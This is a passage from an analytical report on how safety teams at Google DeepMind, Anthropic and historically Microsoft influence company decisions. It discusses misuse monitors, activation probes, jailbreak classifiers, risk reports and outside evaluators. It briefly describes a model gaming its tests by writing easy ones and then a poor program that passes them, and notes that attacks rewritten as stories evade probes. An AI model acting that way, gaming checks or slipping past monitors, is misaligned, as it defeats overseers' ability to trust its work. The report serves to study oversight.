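3. Running cost. Extra training data costs almost nothing once the model is in use, while a second large model that reads every query is very expensive.
4. Implementation cost. How much existing code has to change, and how many other teams have to agree?

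People outside companies tend to overlook how hard a safety technique is to implement. Nanda gives the example of "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers strengthened one concept inside it. Suppose Google wanted to do the same with the concept of being ethical. This would take very little extra computation, but engineers would have to change the heavily optimised code that runs Gemini. Many other teams also use that code, and each would have to check whether the change could break something of theirs. A filter that only reads the model's finished text meets much less resistance.

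One of the team's inventions shows that a technique can work in experiments and still have to wait for adoption. A model that writes both a program and its tests can learn to write easy tests first and then a poor program that passes them. Shah's team trained models without passing the reward for the program back to the test-writing step. An overseer instead scores each step by how useful it looks for what comes next, so the model gains nothing by writing easy tests, even if the overseer could never have spotted the trick. However, the technique needs a lot more human feedback and can discourage good ideas that the overseer doesn't understand. In December 2025 Shah said only that companies might plausibly use it if this kind of cheating became a big problem.

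A safety team is more likely to succeed if it looks for what Nanda calls common ground, a problem that product staff have today and whose solution will also help with more dangerous models later. Product staff will then argue for the solution themselves, even if they don't care about its long-term purpose. Running it in a real product produces data and makes it cheaper. The team can later ask for a small addition to the existing system, which is much easier to get than a whole new component. Writing the code before asking also helps, because a busy engineer then only has to accept it. Google's security engineers have long worked in a similar way.

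Wiblin objected that if safety work makes the product better, the company would presumably do it anyway, so the safety team adds little. Nanda answered that companies are not "efficient markets internally". Nobody has the job of looking across the whole company for missed opportunities, and machine-learning engineers tend to work on problems they can already see. He said the company would deal with a safety problem eventually, but in a hurry and by the standard method of adding training examples, which he thinks would not work for a model that deceives people. The safety team is therefore useful partly because it can have a better fix ready when the rest of the company starts to want one.

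The effectiveness test also gives the company much control over what counts as useful. Shah said that for some time Google DeepMind didn't even try to stop jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model to ignore its rules, because its models weren't capable enough for the company to be much worried about misuse. Meanwhile, outside researchers published jailbreaks and took the lack of a response as evidence that the company couldn't align its models. Once misuse became a serious concern, the company welcomed that kind of research. If it had misjudged when misuse became dangerous, a safety team that worked only on problems the company wanted solved would have been late too.

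### A monitor and its false alarms

Side effects can determine whether a technique that works well in the lab gets used. In a hypothetical example, an assistant receives 100 million prompts a day, of which 1,000 ask for real help with a cyberattack. The safety team offers a monitor that catches 90% of these requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary prompts. Each day it would block 900 requests for help with an attack and about 500,000 ordinary prompts, so only about one in 560 blocked prompts would be harmful.

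The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)),

where p is the share of prompts that are attacks, d is the share of attacks that the monitor catches, and f is the share of ordinary prompts that it flags. When p is as small as one in 100,000, almost everything depends on f. Raising d from 90% to 99% would catch 90 more attacks a day. Lowering f from 0.5% to 0.4% would spare about 100,000 ordinary prompts. A product lead who has to answer users' complaints will ask about f first, and will probably turn this monitor down.

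The safety team could save the monitor by sending the prompts it flags to a slower, more careful language model, which would clear 98% of the false alarms and confirm 95% of the real attacks. The assistant would then block about 10,000 ordinary prompts and 855 attacks a day. The second model is expensive, but it would read only one prompt in 200, so the running cost would stay low. The team would let through 45 attacks a day that the monitor had flagged, in exchange for a monitor that the product lead might accept.

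Google DeepMind's researchers have built small classifiers, called activation probes, that detect cyberattack requests from numbers Gemini already computes while processing a prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Shah, Nanda and Conmy, reports that the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. The researchers set each probe's alarm threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Their selected probe flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts and missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. Using a language model for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain produced a lower error rate than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

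Disguised requests were harder to catch without raising false alarms. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. A more sensitive design missed only 4% of these, but it flagged 44% of very long prompts built from ordinary coding requests, which would make it useless in a product for programmers. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting.

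Still, their findings informed probes that now run in the versions of Gemini the public uses. This is good evidence from 2026 that the team changed the product, and it did so by the route Nanda had described six months earlier. Engineers at Reflection AI, another model developer, have met the same obstacles. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) list accuracy and overhead among the problems that keep companies from widely adopting probes, and warn that blocking too many conversations makes a service unusable. They built a probe into two existing programs for running models. In one, it reduced output by only 0.6%, with the probe running on an extra chip.

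### The trusted adviser

Tools do not help much with decisions such as whether a model is safe enough to launch. For those, Nanda recommends becoming a "neutral, trusted technical advisor", whom decision-makers consult because they expect an honest answer. He says Shah gained considerable influence at Google DeepMind largely in this way. Taking on this role takes a lot of time away from research, since the advisor has to identify the key decision-makers and build a reputation with them.

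The adviser also has to tell executives when a fear is exaggerated. Nanda thinks people in AI safety sometimes feel they must make everything sound dangerous to be heard. He wants his colleagues to call out scaremongering and to describe a somewhat worrying result as somewhat worrying, so that executives will listen when something is seriously wrong. An adviser who objects to every launch doesn't help an executive tell which launches are bad, just as a monitor that flags every prompt doesn't help find attacks.

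The same logic can make an adviser too quiet. An adviser loses some trust with each mistaken objection but usually loses none by staying silent, because nobody hears about an objection that was never made. An adviser protecting their reputation may therefore wait for stronger evidence than the danger justifies. An outsider would see only a calm adviser and few disputes, just as they would at a company with safe models.

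### A crisis on the company's own terms

Nanda likes frontier safety frameworks because he thinks they create "managed crises", which can make product teams want safety work before an accident happens. The company decides in advance what level of a capability would be dangerous without safeguards, sets an alert threshold well below it, and tests its models regularly. If a model crosses the alert threshold, the company has to prepare safeguards, and people feel some of the urgency of a crisis although nobody has been hurt.

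Nanda's example was Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the model card that Google updated in May 2025, the newest version solved 5 of 8 easy, 13 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard challenges on Google's main hacking benchmark. The model had already reached the alert threshold for "Cyber Uplift Level 1", which concerns how much a model could help attackers, but Google judged that it had not reached the dangerous level itself. The company began a response plan to test its models more often and speed up its safeguards. By July, Nanda said, there was "a lot of energy and interest" in developing safeguards against cyberattacks. The paper on probes, which focuses on cyberattacks, followed in January 2026. This order of events fits Nanda's account, although no public record shows whether the response plan funded the probes.

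Models have triggered the alert repeatedly since then. According to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which ConductAtlas excerpts, that model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, and both had reached the alert threshold but not the dangerous level. Google was continuing to add safeguards. Repeated alerts may keep the work funded, or people may get used to them. The framework will be easier to judge when a model reaches the dangerous level and it becomes clear whether the safeguards are ready.

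Shah is much less hopeful that a company can bind itself. He opposes firm public commitments because the best safety measures change as research advances, and because he thinks a company that wants to get out of a commitment will find a way. He trusts Google's statements more than its competitors' because Google is so reluctant to make promises. If he is right, an alert threshold can get people's attention but cannot restrain executives who have decided to ignore it.

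The alert threshold also lets Google avoid testing for dangerous capabilities before every launch. Shah says launch schedules matter a lot inside the company, so staff have a strong incentive to make any pre-launch test as quick as possible. His team can ask for more time, but only up to a point. If capabilities grow smoothly and the threshold leaves enough margin, a test from a month ago or of the previous model should be enough. He makes an exception for a model's willingness to do harm, which small changes in training can alter a great deal. Before any launch, Google DeepMind checks, for instance, whether the model will help write a suicide note or incite violence, and Shah said that "if the numbers are sufficiently bad, we won't launch that model". A bad enough score on these familiar harms therefore seems to work almost like a veto.

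### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The model Nanda used as his example of a managed crisis also prompted a public dispute about Google's openness. According to the campaign group PauseAI, Google released the model free to the public on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about safety testing at the time. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had not published a model card because it considered the release experimental. Fortune (2025) reported that the omission broke promises Google had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

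Google published a six-page card later that spring. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called its information on safety testing "meager". A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of violating the summit pledges (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust' over delayed Gemini*). Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling the pledges and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

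None of this shows that the model was dangerous. Google wrote in the card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that the next model would not reach a dangerous level, which is the reasoning Shah defends. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did reach an alert threshold, and the public could not learn this until weeks after the model became available to everyone. The "experimental" label let Google release the model widely without the usual document, as a product executive explained to the press. Safety staff may have argued for earlier publication and lost, or they may not have thought it worth arguing about.

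Shah's later comments make the second possibility easy to believe. He told 80,000 Hours that the main purpose of a safety report is to record the company's formal decision that a model is safe, and he puts more effort into research papers that explain how the tests work. He divides outsiders' requests into those that make AI safer and those that only make a company spend resources to show it cares, and he refuses the second kind. When Google DeepMind published a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that it left out important results. Shah replied that one of the cyber tests behind the company's decision was good enough to rule out the dangerous level of capability but was still changing too much for him to publish the details. He admitted that improving a test as models advance is "not that easily distinguishable" from moving the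 goalposts.

His preferred remedy is to let outside auditors see the tests and publish what they find. This would serve the public better than a longer model card, if the auditors had enough access. Until they do, outsiders have to rely on what his team reports, and an adviser whose influence depends on executives' trust has little to gain by publishing results that embarrass the executives.

### Can researchers steer a company this large?

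Many technical people join AI companies hoping to influence major decisions, but Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, doubts that most of them can. She told Wiblin, who later put her view to Nanda, that influencing those decisions is a job in itself. It means talking to everyone involved and building agreement, and researchers spend most of their time on research and may not be good at company politics.

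Nanda thought there was some truth in this. Most people who improve safety at Google DeepMind, he said, do not try to steer the company themselves. A few senior people deal with the rest of the company, and the researchers supply them with evidence, cheaper methods and finished code. This division of labour is sensible, but it makes much of the team's influence depend on a handful of people such as Shah and Dragan. If they left, the probes would probably keep running in Gemini, because removing them would take work and leave a gap. But Shah's successor would have to earn the executives' trust again, as each new head of preparedness at OpenAI has had to do.

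Nanda also told 80,000 Hours that he finds it "a bit hard" to hold on to a view his colleagues don't share, and that doing so takes active effort. He was explaining why people like him should probably not join companies that care less about safety, and he did not say that his own views had shifted at Google. But finding the common ground he recommends requires constant contact with product staff, and people who are always learning what colleagues will accept may gradually stop proposing anything else.

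On 1 December 2025, Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his own team was giving up its ambition to reverse-engineer models completely, in favour of work it could test on today's models. He gave a scientific reason that would apply equally to a university researcher, which was that simple methods had outperformed complicated ones in Anthropic's work on whether a model knows it is being tested. A sceptic could still see the change as a product company's priorities reshaping a research agenda. Nanda had said in July that the AGI safety team has "quite a lot of autonomy" to choose its work, and can start on a problem six or twelve months before others see its urgency. A project that no product team is likely to want for five years would be a better test of that autonomy.

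## Anthropic: safety as a founding purpose

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to make AI safer, so its safety teams should have less trouble than most getting leaders to care about the risks. Their difficulty is that the leaders already have a theory of how to reduce them, and it requires the company to keep building some of the most capable models in the world.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, calls this theory the "Race to the Top". According to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic develops and publishes careful practices, and competition for staff and customers then pushes other companies to copy them. When a recruit joins because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that other companies then become much more interested in that practice "almost without fail".

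If he is right, Anthropic's safety staff have a source of influence that Superalignment lacked. In Emerson's terms, the company depends on them for more than their research, because its reputation and hiring would suffer if they resigned in protest. But Amodei also thinks the race to the top works better for the leading company. A researcher who shares his aim but believes that nobody should train the next model would reject that plan. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which leaves open whose belief would count.

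### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic first turned its purpose into rules in September 2023, with the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards for the next level in place before a model reached it. It also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer.

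The officer makes sure the company follows the policy. Under the versions in force until early 2026, the officer also shared the decision about safeguards with the chief executive. Under a 2025 version, staff could report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously, so an employee could bypass a manager who didn't want to hear about a problem if the officer was willing to listen.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. A chief executive can't easily move a co-founder to another job, the way OpenAI moved two heads of preparedness within a year. But Kaplan was also responsible for research that makes models more capable, a combination that the EU's Code of Practice later discouraged. A safety researcher who brought him an objection would have been in much the same position as Shah is with Dragan at Google DeepMind.

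### The February 2026 revision

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced most of this structure with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot show that the risk is acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Calvin's objection with Amodei's reply.

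Anthropic also took on new duties. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, alignment and safeguards, and it grades its own progress toward them. It also writes regular Risk Reports on how much danger its models pose, and has a procedure for outsiders to review the reports.

Under the 2023 policy, safety staff who could show that a model had crossed a level without the right safeguards could point to leaders' earlier promise to pause, as OpenAI's evaluators could with Astra. The Risk Reports now required let the same staff describe the danger publicly and in much more detail, but leaders then have to decide what to do about it.

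Anthropic's reasons for the change have some merit. The company found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. A promise to pause at a threshold means little if nobody can tell whether a model has reached it, and staff may be tempted to answer "not yet" if they know that a "yes" will stop the company. Amodei told Calvin that the company needed flexibility.

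Another argument for Anthropic continuing to develop AI is that a competitor might do it less well. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, supposes that AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and only 60% if a competitor does. Anthropic would then make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. But the 60% may depend on what Anthropic does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence induces others to race, and he considers its standards at the "top" woefully inadequate in any case. If Anthropic's speed lowers everyone's chances, or its extra care raises them only slightly, the case for continuing is much weaker.

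Calvin also objected that a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Anthropic wrote alongside the policy, had no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. California can hold the company to that framework, so a promise there would give safety staff more leverage than one made only in a policy the company can rewrite. Amodei defended the framework on grounds of flexibility too.

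Anthropic has revised the policy often. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) came less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that, between the February and August Risk Reports, the company also updated its thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision lets staff fix a rule that has turned out badly, but a threshold may also change before a researcher has finished testing against it.

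### Three decisions in November 2026

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced three restrictions on the company's work:

1. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.
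2. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, were good enough for more capable models. Amodei gave no end date.
3. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make later models more capable.

The company had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

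Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much smaller estimate of its effect. The median forecast of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland suspects the model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic has not stopped its other research, so its staff can spend December improving their methods with the models they already have and use those improvements in the January run.

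The 14-day wait could have a larger effect, even though it sounds smaller, because it would apply to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which the group expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

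These estimates measure speed, but Amodei said the delay was for security and alignment. Six weeks could still matter if the company used them to fix a weakness that would otherwise have let somebody steal the model. The delay can be judged by what Anthropic can do in January that it could not do in November. Amodei said he would extend it if the progress disappointed him.

### Who asked for the delay?

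Amodei wrote that "we" decided, and he named no safety researcher or Responsible Scaling Officer in the passage announcing the delay. In September, OpenAI's head of safety told reporters which failings had led the company to withhold GPT-6.1. Anthropic has given no comparable account of who raised the concern, what they had measured, or whether anyone opposed them.

The decisions show some traces of safety staff's work. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing of the misuse classifiers that "we found they were not yet at the standard" more capable models require. Somebody must have tested them and reported an unwelcome result. This makes the release pause better evidence of safety staff's influence than the pretraining delay, for which Amodei cited only a higher general standard.

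Anthropic was also under a lot of outside pressure. More than 100 people protested at its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei said that no security incident or credible fear of one had prompted the delay. The delay was probably not a hurried reaction to the protests, since pretraining was due to start in November and a spokesperson had mentioned delays to it six days before Amodei's essay.

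One reader on LessWrong, an online forum about AI risk, wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed the computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were secretly racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. Moving more than 100 people is harder to explain as a normal gap between training runs. The safety teams also grew by order of the chief executive, Amodei, who could move people back when the next deadline approaches, although he described the earlier transfers as indefinite.

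The clearest formal role for safety staff is writing the company's risk assessments. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would take harmful actions of their own and contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic also published a signed review of the report by two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and a review from METR.

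A signed, public review makes it harder for executives to bury a disagreement among staff about the evidence. But the reviewers assess the risk without deciding whether to launch. An employee who accepts that the risk is low but still thinks the company should not take it has to make that argument outside the review.

### A filter the product needs

Of Anthropic's safety methods, misuse classifiers are the one its business most visibly depends on. They are separate programs that read a user's request and the model's answer, and stop the exchange if it would help with, say, a biological weapon. In early 2025 Anthropic's researchers trained a set of them on examples that a language model had written from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In automated tests, these classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests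 and increased the computation needed to run the model by about 24%.

A good classifier helps the product by letting a company sell a model that knows a lot of biology without making the model itself refuse every biology question. It also has commercial costs that a product team would prefer to avoid. Amodei listed Anthropic's strong biological safeguards among the things that had been very costly commercially, and said the company had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons (Mowshowitz reprints the list).

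A product team at Anthropic therefore needs a good classifier largely because the company's leaders will not release a powerful model without one. At Google, Nanda looked for problems that product staff already wanted to solve. Anthropic's leaders created such a problem with this requirement, which made the people who improve the classifiers more useful. The November pause made product teams depend much more on that work, because new frontier models are now on hold until it is done.

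Hickson's theory predicts that this should raise the team's standing. The transfers of staff into safeguards are consistent with that, but Anthropic has not published how its classifier researchers' budget or authority changed, or whether executives now listen to them more on other questions. Their bargaining power is also limited, because the launch can go ahead once the filters meet the standard, even if a colleague in alignment thinks the model is dangerous in a way that no filter on users' requests would catch. Better filters make a release easier to approve without addressing the objection that the company should not have trained the model.

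### Staff who fear the executives will choose profit

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) describes internal debates at the two companies, citing more than two dozen sources. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers would find a way to control them. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely, or to keep the strongest ones for internal use. Researchers and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

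An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company may hold back "even when it costs us". The point about internal models is a good one, since an unreleased OpenAI model carried out the Hugging Face breach, but it isn't a response to the employees who want to stop training.

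Mills's sources are anonymous, and her article does not separate Anthropic's employees from OpenAI's on most points, so it can't show how common the fear is at Anthropic or whether safety staff feel it more than others. Still, if people inside the company took such a fear to a reporter, they may doubt that telling executives would be enough. They may also have raised it internally first and lost the argument.

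Public statements by named staff are harder to interpret. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote on X in September that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", but the post quoted Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, so he was agreeing with his chief executive. At a company whose leader often warns about AI, a safety researcher can sound alarmed in public without much risk. Stronger evidence would be a researcher who publicly opposed a launch that Amodei supported and kept their job and influence.

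Those who disagree more deeply have tended to leave. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke at the protest outside its headquarters. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, some arguing that it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. Each departure weakens the reputation that Amodei relies on for recruiting. But it also removes a critic from the meetings where the company makes decisions, and the remaining staff are on average more likely to accept the plan.

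### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers don't work for Anthropic, so they can disagree with Amodei without risking their jobs. The company's August Risk Report, which covered models up to 15 July, raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In METR's October response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were still limited, and they put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

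They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect an increase in risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their reasoning gives little reassurance about the next model, since a model line that is safe mainly because it can't do enough harm becomes less safe as capabilities grow, unless the company's other protections also improve.

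For this review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and could not check for themselves how Anthropic trained or monitored its models.

Anthropic had already announced a closer arrangement with METR on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, and compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The METR staff publish their findings, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot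 veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI's agreements with its outside assessors followed a month later.

An employee who loses an argument can now tell an informed outsider about it. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautions that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

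METR's next publications show how much a company can hide without a veto. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know they have to take a good deal on trust.

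In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's own staff may have made the same argument before August, but if so, the public did not learn of it until METR made it.

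A month before the access began, the blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not be a meaningful check. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

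METR's criticism in October and November makes it unlikely that friendship has silenced it. The objection about authority is stronger, especially since Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is talking to more. In Emerson's terms, each additional evaluator makes METR easier to replace, though it also gives the public another observer. Amodei has proposed a law requiring every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators. A company could then no longer end the scrutiny altogether, but it could still choose a more lenient evaluator if the law let it make the appointment.

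## Microsoft: security and responsible AI under orders from the top

The slowdowns that Altman and Amodei ordered in 2026 are too recent to show how long a leader's backing lasts, but Microsoft has a much longer record. In 2002 and again in 2024, its most powerful person told every employee to put security ahead of new features. The 2002 order changed how Microsoft built software for years. But by the late 2010s an employee who found a serious flaw could not get it fixed, and in 2024 a US government board called the company's security culture inadequate.

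### The 2002 memo

In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's software and infuriated its customers. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, the company's chairman and chief software architect, emailed all full-time employees a memo on "Trustworthy computing". The Register printed the full text in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). When staff had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, Gates wrote, "we need to choose security". His reason was commercial, since customers would not want new features in software they did not trust.

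Trustworthy Computing was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, thought it more likely to succeed than the other two because it came from the company's top executive.

Microsoft's security staff had already tried to gain influence by being useful. Steve Lipner, who led them, recalls in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that two or three people were at first supposed to review all the code in Windows, an approach he calls "completely naive". The staff then switched to training developers and helping product teams review their own work. Lipner told DevX that his group did this throughout the development of Windows XP, but by late 2001 could see it was not enough for the next versions.

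The group then proposed that the Windows division stop all work except security. Another product group had recently done only security reviews and testing until its software was good enough to ship, and Lipner's team took the same idea to its director and then to a vice-president. "Nobody had ever said yes, but nobody had ever said no," Lipner recalls, and suddenly they were shutting down Windows development. Gates was working on his memo at about the same time, so the security staff had a specific plan ready when he was willing to support one.

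More than 11,000 Windows engineers stopped development for ten weeks of security training, testing and analysis, according to Microsoft (2003). Microsoft's *When It Comes to Protection from Vulnerabilities, Process Trumps "Many Eyes"* later put the cost of training Windows staff at over $200 million. Lipner remembers the weeks as chaotic, with his team only one step ahead of the developers they were teaching. The engineers found about half the bugs they identified through threat modelling, in which developers work out how an attacker could misuse each part of a program. They also turned off or restricted more than 20 services that had run by default. They kept some old features that customers still needed, but switched those off too.

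A security team probably could not have achieved this by being helpful, because each product manager would have lost ten weeks while most of the benefit went to customers and other teams. A leader can order everyone to give up that time together, so that nobody falls behind a colleague who kept writing features.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft could not stop work on Windows every year, so its security staff spread the same tasks across each product's development. They took the plan to senior leaders in 2004. Lipner recalls that the meeting ended early because Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, said "we're going to do this, and we're not going to discuss it anymore". From July 2004 the Security Development Lifecycle was compulsory for most of Microsoft's software, including anything that connected to the internet or handled personal data.

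Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe how it worked:

1. When planning began, the product team asked the central security team for an adviser, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy", who stayed with the product until release.
2. During design, developers modelled the threats and listed every part of the program that an attacker could reach.
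3. While writing the code, they scanned it with automated tools, fed it malformed data to look for failures, and reviewed it by hand.
4. Once the program was complete enough for outside testers, the product team held a "security push", a smaller version of the 2002 halt.
5. Two to six months before the software was finished, the central team carried out a Final Security Review. Its staff questioned the product team and checked the software against newly reported attacks on similar programs. For a major release they also tried to break in.

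In the final review, the central team also rechecked bugs that someone had reported as security problems but the product team had judged harmless. This made it harder for a product team under deadline pressure to dismiss a problem by reclassifying it. Timing also helped, because a finding made four months before release is much easier to act on than one made in the last three weeks.

Lipner and Howard write that the review's purpose was to show the product team and top management how well the software would withstand attack. They call it "not simply a pass/fail exercise," and it did not amount to a veto. If the reviewers found a pattern of flaws, the product team was supposed to address the cause. A product head who disagreed would presumably have taken the dispute to executives, who in 2005 had only recently told everyone to put security first.

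Microsoft deliberately kept the central team small and left product teams responsible for secure code. Its security advisers depended on managers to make engineers do the work, whereas Google and Netflix later relied more on tools that engineers could choose to use. In *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005), Michael Howard said the directive came from Gates and Ballmer and had "1,000 percent buy-in" from top executives.

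### Fewer security bulletins, for several possible reasons

Microsoft measured its progress by counting security bulletins, the notices it published when it fixed a flaw. The table includes counts that Gates sent to customers in 2004 and Howard repeated on a Microsoft blog. Its later Windows figures come from Lipner and Howard's paper, as Naraine reported them.

| Product | Period | Before the new process | After |
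|---|---|---|---|
| Windows server (Gates) | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 |
| Windows server (Lipner and Howard) | First year on sale | 62 | 24 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months either side of an update | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months either side of an update | 7 | 1 |

Both Windows rows compare Windows 2000 with Windows Server 2003 and are supposed to cover only serious flaws, but they are hard to reconcile. If both were right, Microsoft would have issued another 22 bulletins for Windows 2000 and another 15 for Windows Server 2003 in the last 45 days of each system's first year. The company may have counted different things for the two rows.

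Either way, the number fell by more than half, but the new process may not have caused all of the fall. In October 2003, halfway through Windows Server 2003's first year, Microsoft began publishing bulletins once a month and often combined several fixes in one. One bulletin in April 2004 fixed 14 flaws in Windows. The company's total for all products also fell, from 72 bulletins in 2002 to 45 in 2004, even though most customers were still running software written before the memo.

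The researchers who report flaws also tend to study the software that most people use. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (April 2003) predicted that the new server systems would take several years to make up even half of those in use. Comparing each system's first year reduces this problem, since Windows 2000 was once new too, but only if customers adopted both at a similar rate. The SQL Server and Exchange figures have a different weakness, because they compare an earlier period in a product's life with a later one, when people have already found many of the easier bugs.

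Microsoft also rated the severity of its own flaws. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) explains that the company had used three severity levels for Windows 2000 and four for its successor, so it re-rated the old bulletins on the new scale. The correction was reasonable, but the people who made it already knew which result would make Microsoft look good.

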